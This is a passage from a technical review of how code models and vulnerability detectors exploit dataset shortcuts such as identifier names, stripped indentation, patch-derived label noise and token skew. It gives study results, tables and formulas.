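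Germano and colleagues measured the effect of leaving other regularities in the data. Juliet's sound versions usually do their work in `static` functions and have another function that only calls them. The `static` functions appear in 99.7% of sound files and 8.3% of flawed ones, and the calling function appears in 99.6% of sound files and 0.01% of flawed ones. Brust and colleagues had already removed the calling function in 2021. Germano and colleagues made two versions of Juliet without comments or telltale names, removed these structural patterns from only one, and trained a CodeBERT classifier on each.

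| Training data | Accuracy with the patterns present | Accuracy with the patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns present | 99.6% | 63.0% |
| Patterns removed | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The first classifier had learned to recognise non-vulnerable files by the patterns, so without them it labelled most of these files vulnerable. The words "good" and "bad" did not cause its 37-point drop, because neither version contained them. As with the detectors that Suneja and colleagues tested, hiding the names did not make the model base its predictions on the flaw. The second classifier may also have learned other shortcuts, since Juliet's programs are artificial and Germano and colleagues concede that they may have missed some cues.

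### code2vec and its variable names

Outside Juliet, names rarely make the answer so obvious, but early neural models of code relied on them heavily. code2vec, released in 2019, converts a Java method into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other classifiers can then use. It parses the method into a syntax tree and collects paths between the tree's leaves. For `x = 7`, one path goes from `x` up to the assignment and down to `7`. The network is trained to predict the method's name from its body, and it learns how much weight to give each path. Variable names are leaves of the tree, so they are part of the input.

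*Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (Compton, Frank and colleagues, 2020) showed that small edits can mislead the model. Given a method that computes a factorial, code2vec predicted `factorial` with a probability of 48%. After the parameter was renamed from `n` to `total`, it predicted `getTotal` with a probability of 84%. In another method, a typing error that turned `done` into `don` changed the top prediction from `done` to `createMessage`, again with a higher probability than the correct prediction had received.

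To reduce this dependence, Compton and colleagues retrained code2vec on about 13.7 million methods in which every variable name was a random string. The model treats these strings as unknown words, so it cannot learn from them. The F1 scores for predicting method names were as follows:

| Training data | Test data with original names | Test data with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 0.433 | 0.343 |
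| Random names | 0.384 | 0.386 |

The original model scored 0.090 lower without the names, and retraining recovered 0.043 of that, or nearly half. The remaining 0.047 probably reflects information that only the names carried. For example, many Java methods only return a field, and nobody can tell that such a method is called `getName` if the field is called `FDGHSXJF`. The retrained model also had slightly less training data, but this hardly mattered, since a control model trained on the same amount of data with the original names scored 0.431.

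### Nonsense names and misleading names

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, separated the effects of different kinds of name. They tested GraphCodeBERT, a successor to CodeBERT also trained on the flow of data between variables, on two tasks. In code search, the model receives an English description and must find the matching function among 999 others. The score, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 for ranking the right function first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

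The researchers replaced the names of variables, defined functions, called functions, or all three. The new names were either nonsense (random strings) or misleading (names shuffled from elsewhere in the code, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`). They trained a separate model for each condition. The table gives the results for Java as percentages, with nonsense names first and misleading names second.

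| Names replaced | Code search (mean reciprocal rank) | Clone detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 94.9 |
| Variables | 67.7 / 67.1 | 92.6 / 92.5 |
| The function's own name | 60.9 / 58.4 | 94.0 / 94.3 |
| Called functions | 69.8 / 69.8 | 94.7 / 93.7 |
| All three | 17.4 / 17.0 | 86.8 / 84.8 |

Code search gets somewhat worse when one kind of name is replaced, and much worse when all three are replaced together. With nonsense names, the three separate losses add up to less than 13 points, while the combined loss is 53. The likely reason is that the names carry overlapping information. A function called `bubble_sort` may contain a variable called `sorted` and a call to `swap`, so any one of these names still indicates the subject when the others are replaced.

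Wang and colleagues conclude that misleading names do more harm than nonsense names, and there is good reason to expect this. A random string carries no information about the code, but the model has already learned a meaning for `aes_encryption` in earlier training, and here that meaning is wrong. However, the measured difference is small. Misleading names reduced performance by an average of only 0.8 points more than nonsense names across the eight Java comparisons, and they did slightly less harm in one of them.

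The experiment was not well suited to finding a larger difference, because the researchers trained and tested each model on the same kind of names. A model trained only on shuffled names could learn to rely on them less. A model trained on accurate names and then tested on false ones would not have had that chance. The smallest differences in the table also deserve little weight, because the scores for unchanged names come from GraphCodeBERT's original paper and not from a model trained in the same way as the others.

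### Vulnerability detectors on real code

*Impact of identifier normalization on vulnerability detection techniques* (Hinrichs, Diercks and Scandariato, 2025) compared three kinds of tool for finding security flaws on Big-Vul, first with the original names and then with generic names for variables and functions.

| Tool | Original names | Generic names |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysers (Flawfinder, Cppcheck) | F1 of about 0.1 | No change |
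| Trained detectors such as LineVul | F1 of about 0.9 | Marked drop |
| Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, without further training | Poor | Poor |
| Llama 3 after training on the task | Good | Similar |

Static analysers apply hand-written rules that do not depend on local variable names. Their stability means little here, because an F1 score of 0.1 cannot fall far. LineVul's drop is more informative, because it shows that its score of 0.9 depended on the original names. The comparison does not show whether the drop came from false associations LineVul had learned, lost information or unfamiliar text.

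The result for Llama 3 suggests that a trained model can score well without the original names. The type of model may not be the reason, however. If the training data included generic names, LineVul might have become just as stable with the same training.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison of 17 models, found that most coped fairly well with abstracted code, which suggests that their predictions did not depend on words alone. The models did less well when the researchers normalised the training and test data by different rules, so unfamiliar text may be part of the problem. How the data were split may also explain some of the disagreement over LineVul. The researchers trained on older functions and tested on newer ones, whereas a random split can put near-copies of the same function in both sets, which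 makes remembered names especially useful.

The choice of new names also matters. The CausalVul paper, which proposes a method for training vulnerability detectors to ignore spurious features, found that carefully chosen names hurt detectors' performance, while random ones had little effect. A detector that performs well under random renaming may therefore still be easy to mislead.

In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained a linear classifier on how often words and word pairs occurred in Devign's functions. When Chiu replaced every identifier in the test functions with a single placeholder, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.638 to 0.527. On this data, random guessing scores about 0.46 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

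A second classifier also scored lower after the replacement, falling from 0.638 to 0.550, although it used only five measurements that should not depend on names: the number of lines, tokens and parameters, the depth of nesting, and an estimate of how many branches the code has. The replacement must therefore have changed something besides names. Only the difference between the two classifiers' drops, about 0.02, can reasonably count as an effect of names.

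The same problem affects Chiu's test across projects. When the classifiers were trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU, replacing names with the placeholder slightly improved the word-based classifier, from 0.423 to 0.433. Chiu suggests that the placeholder removed misleading project-specific names. This explanation is doubtful because the classifier that uses no names improved more, from 0.434 to 0.461.

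### Function names as a guide for reviewers

Some researchers treat dependence on names as useful rather than as a weakness. They use names to help security reviewers, who cannot read everything, decide where to start. Functions that read outside input are often vulnerable, and their names often contain words like `read` or `input`.

LAVDNN, a neural network from 2019, takes this idea to its limit by looking at nothing except the function's name, one character at a time. Its developers reported scores of about 0.91 on a measure called F2. Like F1, this combines precision and recall, but it penalises missed flaws more than false alarms. With TP for flaws found, FN for flaws missed and FP for false alarms,

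F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

Binkley, Moonen and Isaacman (2022), in *Featherweight assisted vulnerability discovery*, retested LAVDNN on six open-source projects and built a much simpler alternative. The simpler tool splits function names into words, then adds points to a word when it appears in the name of a flawed function and subtracts points when it appears in the name of a sound one. This produces a list of "dangerous" words, and the tool flags a function if a large enough share of the words in its name are on the list.

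| Project | Flawed / sound function names | Flag everything | LAVDNN | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | 49 / 10,102 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| FFmpeg | 184 / 4,379 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.375 |
| LibPNG | 31 / 491 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.651 |
| LibTIFF | 75 / 522 | 0.410 | 0.292 | 0.434 |
| Pidgin | 26 / 6,722 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.629 |
| VLC | 37 / 2,699 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.247 |

In four of the six projects, LAVDNN did worse than flagging every function would have. The word list did much better in most of them, even though it had little to work with. The F2 score of 0.629 on Pidgin is about what a tool would get if it found 17 of the 26 flawed functions and raised 14 false alarms. Such a tool would be useful to a reviewer with 6,748 functions to check.

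The method works because some words mark parts of a program where people have already found flaws. In Pidgin, a chat program, `mxit` occurs in six function names, and all six functions are flawed. In LibPNG, `handle` occurs in 15, of which ten are flawed. Such words are reasonable evidence for deciding where to look next, but they would not have helped anyone find the first flaw in the `mxit` code.

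These words are also of little use in other projects. When Binkley and colleagues trained the word list on five projects and tested it on the sixth, the average F2 score was 0.196, about half the average of 0.39 for training and testing within one project. Project-specific names are therefore useful to a reviewer working within one project, but they are a shortcut for a detector meant to work on any project.

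A function's name also doesn't show whether someone has fixed the flaw. Programmers normally keep the name when they repair a function, so a model that sees only the name must give both versions the same answer and would fail any paired test. Binkley and colleagues avoid this problem by offering their method as a way to choose code for closer inspection, not as a detector.

### Which names matter, and for which tasks

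The importance of each kind of name depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' code search experiment, the function's own name mattered most, presumably because it is often a short description of what the function does and the search query is a longer one. Replacing it with nonsense lowered performance by 9 points in Java and 13 in Python. Replacing variable names lowered it by 3 points in Java and 8 in Python. The researchers attribute this difference to Java declaring the type of each variable, which makes up for some of the missing meaning. In clone detection, nonsense variable names lowered performance by about 2 points and nonsense function names by only 1.

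Compton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, comparing embeddings from the original code2vec with those from the version retrained on random variable names in seven classification problems. The scores are kappa values, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

| Task | Trained on original names | Trained on random names |
|---|---|---|
| Image-processing or web code | 0.952 | 0.991 |
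| Type of algorithm | 0.699 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Files with bugs | 0.265 | 0.285 |
| Type of malware | 0.448 | 0.449 |
| Author | 0.261 | 0.200 |

Training without variable names helped most with recognising what a program is for, a task where names might be expected to help. It gave a small but real improvement in finding bugs, though models trained with and without names were both poor at this. It made no difference for malware, perhaps because malware writers often scramble the names themselves.

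Only author identification became clearly worse. The data for this task were solutions to programming exercises by 13 people, many of whom had solved the same problems, so what the code did was little help in identifying its author. A person's choice of variable names is relevant evidence of authorship. Names are also relevant in code search and method-name prediction, but there it is because the model has to connect code with the words people use for it.

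Whether a name matters for detecting security flaws depends on where it comes from. A local variable's name is irrelevant, but a detector that didn't distinguish `memcpy` from a harmless function would miss the overflow in `store_name`. Brust and colleagues therefore scrambled the local names in Juliet but left the library calls unchanged.

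## Can indentation and formatting alone produce a high score?

In C, indentation and line breaks do not affect what a program does, so they cannot make a function vulnerable, though they may help to identify who or what wrote it. Yet LineVul, a vulnerability detector that many later studies use for comparison, lost more than half of its F1 score when researchers removed leading and trailing spaces from each line.

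### LineVul without its spaces

LineVul's developers reported an F1 score of 91% on Big-Vul in 2022. Yin, Ni and Wang (2024), in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, got only 27% with the same detector on the same dataset. To find out why, they ran LineVul's published code with its published data and got roughly the original score. They then applied the three cleaning steps from their study in turn, retraining and testing the detector each time. They did the same with UniXcoder, another small model of code.

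| Data | LineVul (F1) | UniXcoder (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 90% | 86% |
| Blank lines removed | 85% | 85% |
| Comments removed | 86% | 85% |
| Leading and trailing spaces removed | 40% | 26% |

After the last step, LineVul found 37% of the flaws, and 45% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was still 94%, but labelling every function safe would have matched that. The further fall in F1 score to 27% in the main comparison probably comes from the training data, which Yin and colleagues balanced for that comparison so that half of the functions were flawed. With that training, LineVul found 62% of the flaws, but only 17% of its alarms were correct.

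Yin and colleagues accept the lower score as the correct one. They suggest that models of this type perform worse because they attend to every token, including tokens that mean nothing in C. But the researchers retrained LineVul on the trimmed code, so it could have adapted to the change. Because it still lost 46 points, the spaces had probably carried information about the label.

### How the spaces gave the answer away

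Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StagedVulBERT*, identify a source for that information. LineVul's preprocessing had removed all indentation from the vulnerable functions and left it in the others. Two functions in the training data might then have looked like this, the first with the label "vulnerable" and the second with the label "not vulnerable":

```c
static int store_name(const char *src, size_t len)
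{
char user_buf[32];

memcpy(user_buf, src, len);
return add_user(user_buf, len);
}
```

```c
static int count_names(const struct entry *e)
{
    int n = 0;

    while (e) {
        n++;
        e = e->next;
    }
    return n;
}
```

A detector can label both correctly by checking whether any line starts with a space, without comparing the size of the buffer with the length of the copy. It would label `store_name` safe if someone indented it, and raise a false alarm if someone removed the indentation from `count_names`. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the test functions went through the same preprocessing.

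The cue is also highly available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, because most lines in a function body normally start with spaces. The explanation fits the results of the three cleaning steps, since deleting blank lines or comments keeps the difference between the two classes, but trimming every line removes it.

### Does this explain the whole drop?

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues reran LineVul on Big-Vul without the faulty preprocessing step, and its F1 score was still 85.7%. If that step fully explained the high score, leaving it out should have lowered the score about as much as trimming every function did.

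Trimming may also remove useful information. Indentation shows at a glance which statements belong to a loop or a condition, and this might help a model as it helps people. In *Line-level Semantic Structure Learning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) roughly measure this benefit by comparing the usual preprocessing for models such as CodeBERT, which discards line breaks and indentation, with a version that keeps both.

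On Devign, keeping the layout raised the accuracy of all five models tested, by between 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points. CodeBERT, for example, went from 63.6% to 66.0%, and UniXcoder from 65.8% to 68.9%. On ReVeal, a dataset of functions from Chromium and Debian Linux, the F1 score rose for two models and fell for three. On part of PrimeVul, two versions of UniXcoder each gained less than one percentage point of accuracy.

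Keeping the layout also lengthened the average Devign function from 560 to 724 tokens, so less of the code fits within a short input limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to a better grasp of the code's structure. Some of the gain could instead come from a shortcut, since Devign's functions come from only two projects and layout may help a model tell them apart. Ordinary layout added about three points at most, far too little to account for LineVul's loss of 46.

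More likely, the data that Jiang and colleagues used still had some difference in layout between the two classes. Other models also did much better on their version of Big-Vul than on the trimmed one. A detector called SVulD had an F1 score of 76% in Jiang and colleagues' study and 34% in Yin and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-Coder, a larger language model that both teams trained on the task, scored 74% and 27%. Balanced training may account for part of these gaps, but it seems to have lowered LineVul's score by only 13 points. This explanation is still an inference, but anyone with the data could check it by counting the leading spaces in each class.

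### Which later results inherited the data?

In *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2024) trained and tested their models on the data splits that LineVul's developers had published. LineVul scored 93% on F1 and UniXcoder 95%. Combining UniXcoder with their own detector, DeepDFA, raised the F1 score to 96.5%, which they reported as the best result so far on Big-Vul.

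Several of the paper's other results look like effects of the artifact, which the paper does not discuss. Plain CodeBERT scored only 21%, 72 points below LineVul, even though LineVul is CodeBERT with further training on the same task. A difference in preprocessing could explain the gap. If CodeBERT's input went through the usual pipeline, which discards indentation, CodeBERT could not use the cue that was available to LineVul.

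The detectors also needed few examples. With 755 training functions, 56 of them flawed, LineVul reached 78% and UniXcoder 79%. Those 56 examples are enough to learn that flawed functions have no indentation, even though they are very few for learning what Big-Vul's many types of flaw look like.

Steenhoek and colleagues also tested the detectors on projects absent from the training data, where LineVul still scored 71% and UniXcoder 77%. Such a test normally guards against shortcuts based on naming and style, which differ between projects, but not against a preprocessing artifact that is the same in every project. On a small separate collection of real bugs, neither detector flagged any of them, as one would expect if they treated normal indentation as a sign of safety.

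A model can also score fairly high on these data without using layout. DeepDFA on its own scored 68%, and its input is a graph of the program's statements and variable definitions, which contains no indentation.

Two attribution studies discussed earlier probably used the same data too. Pintore and colleagues and Al Debeyan and colleagues both tested LineVul on 1,055 flawed functions, the same number as in Jiang and colleagues' test set. Jiang and colleagues' training set also matches the published LineVul split in size. If the data were the same, it is not surprising that Pintore and colleagues found so little of the detectors' attention on the flawed lines.

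### Reformatting only the test functions

Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, approached the problem from the other side. They trained detectors on Big-Vul in the normal way and then changed the appearance of the test functions. Their starting point is a causal diagram:

```text
            +--> causal features C --+
  code X ---|                        |---> representation R ---> label Y
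            +--> artifacts A --------+
```

*C* stands for the core features and *A* for features that come with the code but do not make it vulnerable. Both feed into *R*, the model's internal representation of the function, which the model uses to predict the label *Y*. If a model relies only on *C*, changing *A* should not change its prediction.

Imgrund and colleagues name three sources of artifacts, and note that there could be any number of others:

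- Coding style differs between projects, many of which format their code automatically. If one project contributes more flawed functions than another, its style becomes a sign of flaws.
- Control flow differs too, because some programmers split work into many small functions and others do not.
- Naming conventions also vary from project to project.

They illustrate the problem with a function from the PHP language's source code that converts a value to a number without checking its type. LineVul correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but it gave the most weight to a harmless line that fills a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros. The tokens that stood out on that line were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. All three occurred together in 198 vulnerable training functions and 67 others, so about three quarters of the functions containing them were vulnerable, compared with 7% of the whole dataset. When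 the researchers rewrote the numbers on that line in a form meant to preserve their values and rearranged some of the code, LineVul classified the function as clean, even though the flaw was still there.

For the main experiment, they applied three kinds of transformation to the test functions:

- Restyling used a standard tool, clang-format, to lay out the code according to the published style of Chromium, Google, LLVM or Mozilla.
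- "Uglification" removed comments, replaced every variable name with twelve random letters and made the layout uniform. A second version also deleted all unnecessary whitespace.
- Obfuscation renamed functions as well as variables, removed comments, inserted useless statements and functions, and rewrote numbers. Two further versions then formatted the result or deleted its whitespace.

Besides LineVul, the researchers tested CodeT5+, a language model for code with about 220 million parameters. They compared both with two graph networks, ReVeal (also the name of the dataset) and CGIN, and with StackLSTM, a recurrent network with added memory. The table gives balanced accuracy.

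| Test functions | ReVeal | CGIN | StackLSTM | CodeT5+ | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Restyled (range over four styles) | 63.4–63.6% | 60.4–63.4% | 62.8% | 59.0–59.2% | 57.7–59.0% |
| Uglified, uniform layout | 62.3% | 58.0% | 61.0% | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Obfuscated | 50.5% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Obfuscated, then formatted | 50.5% | 56.1% | 50.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |

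Restyling is the most informative of these tests. It leaves the names and operations unchanged, so it removes no legitimate evidence, and code in Google's or Mozilla's style is ordinary. LineVul and CodeT5+ each lost about 35 points under all four styles and scored below the three older designs that they had seemed to beat by 30 points.

The results for uglified code are harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the names may have contained useful information. The lowest scores in the table, 37% for CodeT5+ and 41% for LineVul, were on obfuscated code with a standard layout. A detector that had only lost its cue would guess and score about 50%, so something in the edited code must have led these two to the wrong label.

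Imgrund and colleagues conclude from the steady scores of ReVeal, CGIN and StackLSTM that the models rely on causal features. That seems too generous. The graph networks work from the program's structure, so a change of layout would barely affect them whatever else they had learned. ReVeal and StackLSTM also fell to the level of guessing on obfuscated code, and a score of 63% can't drop much before it reaches that level.

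### A measure of the effect

To summarise the damage in one number, the paper defines a confounding effect *c*:

c = [Σₐ M(f(kₐ(x))) · P(a) − M(f(x))] / M(f(x))

Here *f* is the detector, *x* is the set of original test functions, and *kₐ(x)* is the same set after transformation *a*. *M* measures performance, in this case as balanced accuracy, and *P(a)* is the weight given to each transformation. The formula compares the detector's weighted average score on the transformed functions with its score on the originals. A value of zero means that changing the code's appearance makes no difference to the score on average.

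The weights depend on how natural each version is, as measured by a language model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the researchers take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the whole text. They then scale the means so that the weights add up to 1. For example, if the mean is 0.6 for a restyled version and 0.3 for an obfuscated one, the restyled version counts twice as much. This keeps bizarre code from dominating the result, although code that scores as natural may not resemble the code a detector is used on in practice.

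LineVul's weighted score, which the paper calls causal accuracy, was 58.71%. Its confounding effect is therefore

c = (58.71 − 93.09) / 93.09 ≈ −0.37

or a loss of 37%. For CodeT5+, the weighted score in the paper's table is 59.09%, which gives a loss of 38%. (The paper's text has 59.80%, but in the table that figure belongs to a different version of the model.) ReVeal's score rose by 1%.

The loss is larger than it looks from these percentages, because guessing alone gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. LineVul was 43 points better than guessing on the original functions and 9 points better on the weighted average, so it lost about four fifths of its advantage.

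The published scores do not quite follow the printed formula. ReVeal's causal accuracy is 64.2%, higher than its accuracy on any single version of the code, which is impossible for a weighted average of those accuracies. The researchers evidently combined the detector's predictions across versions before measuring accuracy, as their description of causal accuracy suggests. This does not change the conclusion for LineVul, whose accuracy fell below 60% under every transformation.

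Restyling had much less effect on which lines the detectors focused on. The line that received the most attention from LineVul was flawed in 40% of the vulnerable functions before restyling and in 36% to 39% afterwards, compared with 26% to 29% for a randomly chosen line. For CodeT5+, the share rose from 39% to between 41% and 45%. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that CodeT5+ attends to the right code but classifies it wrongly. Another possible explanation is that the measure has little to do with how the model classifies code. It uses attention in the network's first layer, and the figures for CodeT5+ were identical to two decimal places whether the researchers had trained it on original, reformatted or tokenised code.

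### What the repairs achieved

The simplest fix was to give all training functions the same layout. LineVul then scored between 67.6% and 68.7% on restyled test functions, about ten points higher than before, and CodeT5+ scored about 66%. These were the best results on restyled code. LineVul's confounding effect shrank from −37% to −19%, but it scored only 56% on uglified code, so it probably still depended on names.

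After training on uniformly formatted code, LineVul scored 83.6% on the original test functions, 15 points more than on functions with a standard layout like that of its training data. The original layout evidently still helped the model, but it is unclear how it could have learned to use layout from uniform examples. Imgrund and colleagues say only that some artifacts probably remain after formatting.

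A stricter repair splits the code into tokens with a language-specific tokenizer and joins them with single spaces, so indentation and line breaks never reach the model. After this treatment, LineVul scored 65.2% on the original functions and almost exactly the same in all four styles, and its confounding effect was close to zero. CodeT5+ scored only about 60%. The researchers suspect that code without line breaks is too unlike the text these models were first trained on.

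A third approach, CGIN, changes the training procedure. The model learns to divide each program graph into a causal part and a trivial part. Training rewards correct predictions from the causal part and pushes predictions from the trivial part towards an even split between the labels. It also combines the causal part of one program with the trivial part of another and requires the prediction to stay the same, so that the model learns to ignore the trivial part. CGIN's balanced accuracy was at least 55% under every transformation, unlike that of ReVeal or StackLSTM, but it never exceeded 64%.

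The repairs also helped on other data. On functions from Chromium and Debian, LineVul's balanced accuracy was 50% with the original training, 55% with tokenised code and 64% with uniformly formatted code.

### Do the two cases have the same cause?

Imgrund and colleagues do not mention that indentation was removed from only one class, and they attribute the influence of style to differences between projects. That explanation fits Big-Vul poorly. According to *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024), Big-Vul labels functions changed by a security fix as vulnerable and the unchanged functions in the same files as non-vulnerable, and functions in one file usually share a style. House style might still help a detector a little, because some projects have a larger share of flawed functions, but it could hardly produce a score of 93%, whereas preprocessing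 that treats the two classes differently could.

The two teams' numbers also agree well, although they removed the layout in different ways before retraining the same detector. LineVul's balanced accuracy, calculated from the precision and recall that Yin and colleagues report, was about 93% before they trimmed the spaces and 67% afterwards. In *Broken Promises*, it was 93% on the original functions and 65% for the version of the detector that received no layout.

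Stripped indentation plausibly caused both results, but this is an inference, because the two studies may not have used the same copy of the dataset. Imgrund and colleagues report that the dataset has 26,635 vulnerable and 352,606 non-vulnerable functions, about twice the usual total of 188,636, and they do not explain the difference.

The errors on restyled code would be a good test. All four styles indent the bodies of functions, so if LineVul had learned to associate missing indentation with flaws, restyling would make flawed functions look safe without making sound ones look less safe. Nearly all of its new errors would then be missed flaws. A balanced accuracy of 59% could mean that it still recognised every sound function but found only 18% of the flaws. If project style were responsible, there would probably be many more false alarms as well. Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds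 of error, so the published scores don't show which explanation is right.

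## What else in vulnerability datasets gives the label away?

A preprocessing error removed the indentation from Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. Other artifacts come from the standard way of building vulnerability datasets, in which researchers collect security patches and assume that the code each patch changed was vulnerable.

### Labels from patches

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, explain the appeal of this method. It takes an expert to judge whether a function is flawed, but a script can collect patches by the thousand. The usual procedure has four steps:

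1. Find commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fix security flaws, through the CVE register or by searching commit messages for security terms.
2. List every function that each commit changed.
3. Label the old versions of these functions "vulnerable".
4. Label other functions "not vulnerable", for example those in the same files that the commit left alone.

Suppose a programmer repairs `store_name` with this commit, where a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one:

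```diff
 static int store_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
     char user_buf[32];
+    if (len > sizeof(user_buf)) return -1;
     memcpy(user_buf, src, len);
     return add_user(user_buf, len);
 }
 static int handle_login(const struct packet *p) {
-    store_name(p->name, p->name_len);
+    if (store_name(p->name, p->name_len) < 0) return -1;
     return send_reply(p);
 }
 static int log_request(void) {
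-    int n = 0;   /* counter */
+    int n = 0;
     return write_log(n);
 }
```

The procedure labels all three old functions "vulnerable", but only `store_name` had the flaw. The programmer changed `handle_login` to deal with the new error code and incidentally deleted a comment in `log_request`.

Such mistakes are common. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) randomly drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets. Two security researchers independently examined every function and its patch, which took more than 150 hours. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

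| Verdict on 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" | Big-Vul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the flaw | 39 | 47 | 65 |
| The commit did not fix a security flaw | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Changed only to fit a repair elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Unrelated change, such as tidying | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| No decision | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The result for Devign is surprising because experts reviewed its code changes by hand, which took 600 hours according to Nong and colleagues. Risse and colleagues blame the keyword search that selected the commits. The audit was also strict, because the two researchers counted a function as not vulnerable if it was dangerous only because it called a flawed one. An earlier audit with a looser rule had found at least 20% of Devign's labels wrong. The two figures also differ because the earlier audit included functions labelled "not vulnerable", and those labels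 are more often right.

These labels are based on what programmers changed, so anything that distinguishes changed code from unchanged code can predict them. One such cue is the project a function comes from. Some projects report their flaws carefully and mention security in their commit messages, while others fix flaws without mentioning them. More functions from the careful projects get the label "vulnerable", even if their code is no worse.

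The file a function comes from can also give away its label. Flaws tend to turn up in code that handles outside input, such as file parsers. If the safe examples come from elsewhere, words common in that kind of code become signs of a flaw. Big-Vul reduces this problem by taking its safe functions from the same files as its vulnerable ones.

Even within a file, patching habits affect which functions get labelled vulnerable. A commit is more likely to change a long function than a short one, so length probably predicts the label to some extent. When programmers tidy code in the same commit as a repair, the untidy functions get the label too. The source of a patch also matters. Nong and colleagues describe models trained to recognise security patches using examples linked from the US National Vulnerability Database. These models lost up to 90% of their F1 score on security patches from elsewhere,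 because patches from the two sources were easy to tell apart.

### VulDeePecker's buffers

Some artifacts show up in simple counts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the early detector VulDeePecker. VulDeePecker's dataset has 39,757 code snippets from the National Vulnerability Database and the SARD archive, all related to buffer errors. Of these, 10,444 (26%) are labelled vulnerable.

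The researchers read a random sample of the snippets and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted buffers across the whole dataset and found that 115 of the 116 with room for 32 characters were in safe snippets. A 32-character buffer is no safer than a 100-character one, since an overflow depends on whether the data fit.

They then trained VulDeePecker and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through its layers to the input tokens. For each training snippet, they recorded the ten most relevant tokens. `INT1`, a placeholder for a number, was in the top ten for 71% of snippets, an opening bracket for 61% and an asterisk for 47%. Variable names cannot explain the detector's success, because preprocessing had replaced them with placeholders such as `VAR0`.

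Arp and colleagues conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts. The token ranking is weak evidence for this, because a token that occurs in almost every snippet has more chances to reach a top ten. The evidence for a link to buffer sizes is even weaker. Buffer sizes are skewed in the dataset, but VulDeePecker could not have used them directly, because preprocessing had replaced the numbers as well and it could not tell a buffer of 32 characters from one of 100.

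The missing numbers do support the conclusion in another way. Preprocessing also cut each snippet to 50 tokens, and the researchers note that some snippets then lacked enough information to decide whether the data fit the buffer. VulDeePecker still found 81.8% of the flaws, with false alarms on 2.9% of the safe snippets, so it must often have reached the right label without comparing the size of the data with that of the buffer.

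The researchers got better results with a much simpler model, a linear classifier trained on sequences of three neighbouring tokens, with no information about where in the snippet each sequence occurred.

| Model | Parameters | Flaws found at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 81.8% |
| Automatically chosen mix of standard models | 850,000 | 89.4% |
| Linear model on three-token sequences | 66,000 | 96.3% |

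The linear model missed about one flaw for every five that VulDeePecker missed. It cannot follow a value from its declaration to a copy several lines later, so nearly all of these labels must be predictable from short fragments of code. As with any partial-input baseline, this result describes the dataset and does not prove that VulDeePecker used the same fragments. But VulDeePecker's high score was the main reason to believe that it had learned to follow data through a program, and this result removes that reason.

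### Measuring a token's skew

With thousands of tokens to check, researchers need a statistic to tell real skew from chance. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, defines an artifact as a pair of a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*). This definition also covers legitimate evidence. It applies to true probabilities, but in a finite dataset almost every token's class split differs slightly from the overall split, and a token that occurs once is always 100% in one class.

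Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore use a z-score that also takes account of how often a token occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here *n* is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the token and the label were unrelated. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ under that assumption.

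In Gardner and colleagues' main example the three labels are equally common, so p₀ is one third. For an unbalanced dataset, *CKBP v2* (2023), a collection of common-sense statements, sets p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset. In VulDeePecker's data, 29,313 of the 39,757 snippets are safe, so p₀ is 0.737. For buffers of size 32,

z = (0.991 − 0.737) / √(0.737 × 0.263 / 116) = 0.254 / 0.041 ≈ 6.2

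The same calculation for the other sizes that Arp and colleagues list gives:

| Buffer size | Occurrences | In safe snippets | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 53 (75.7%) | 0.4 |
| 32 | 116 | 115 (99.1%) | 6.2 |
| 100 | 6,364 | 4,315 (67.8%) | −10.7 |
| 128 | 26 | 24 (92.3%) | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96 (96.0%) | 5.1 |

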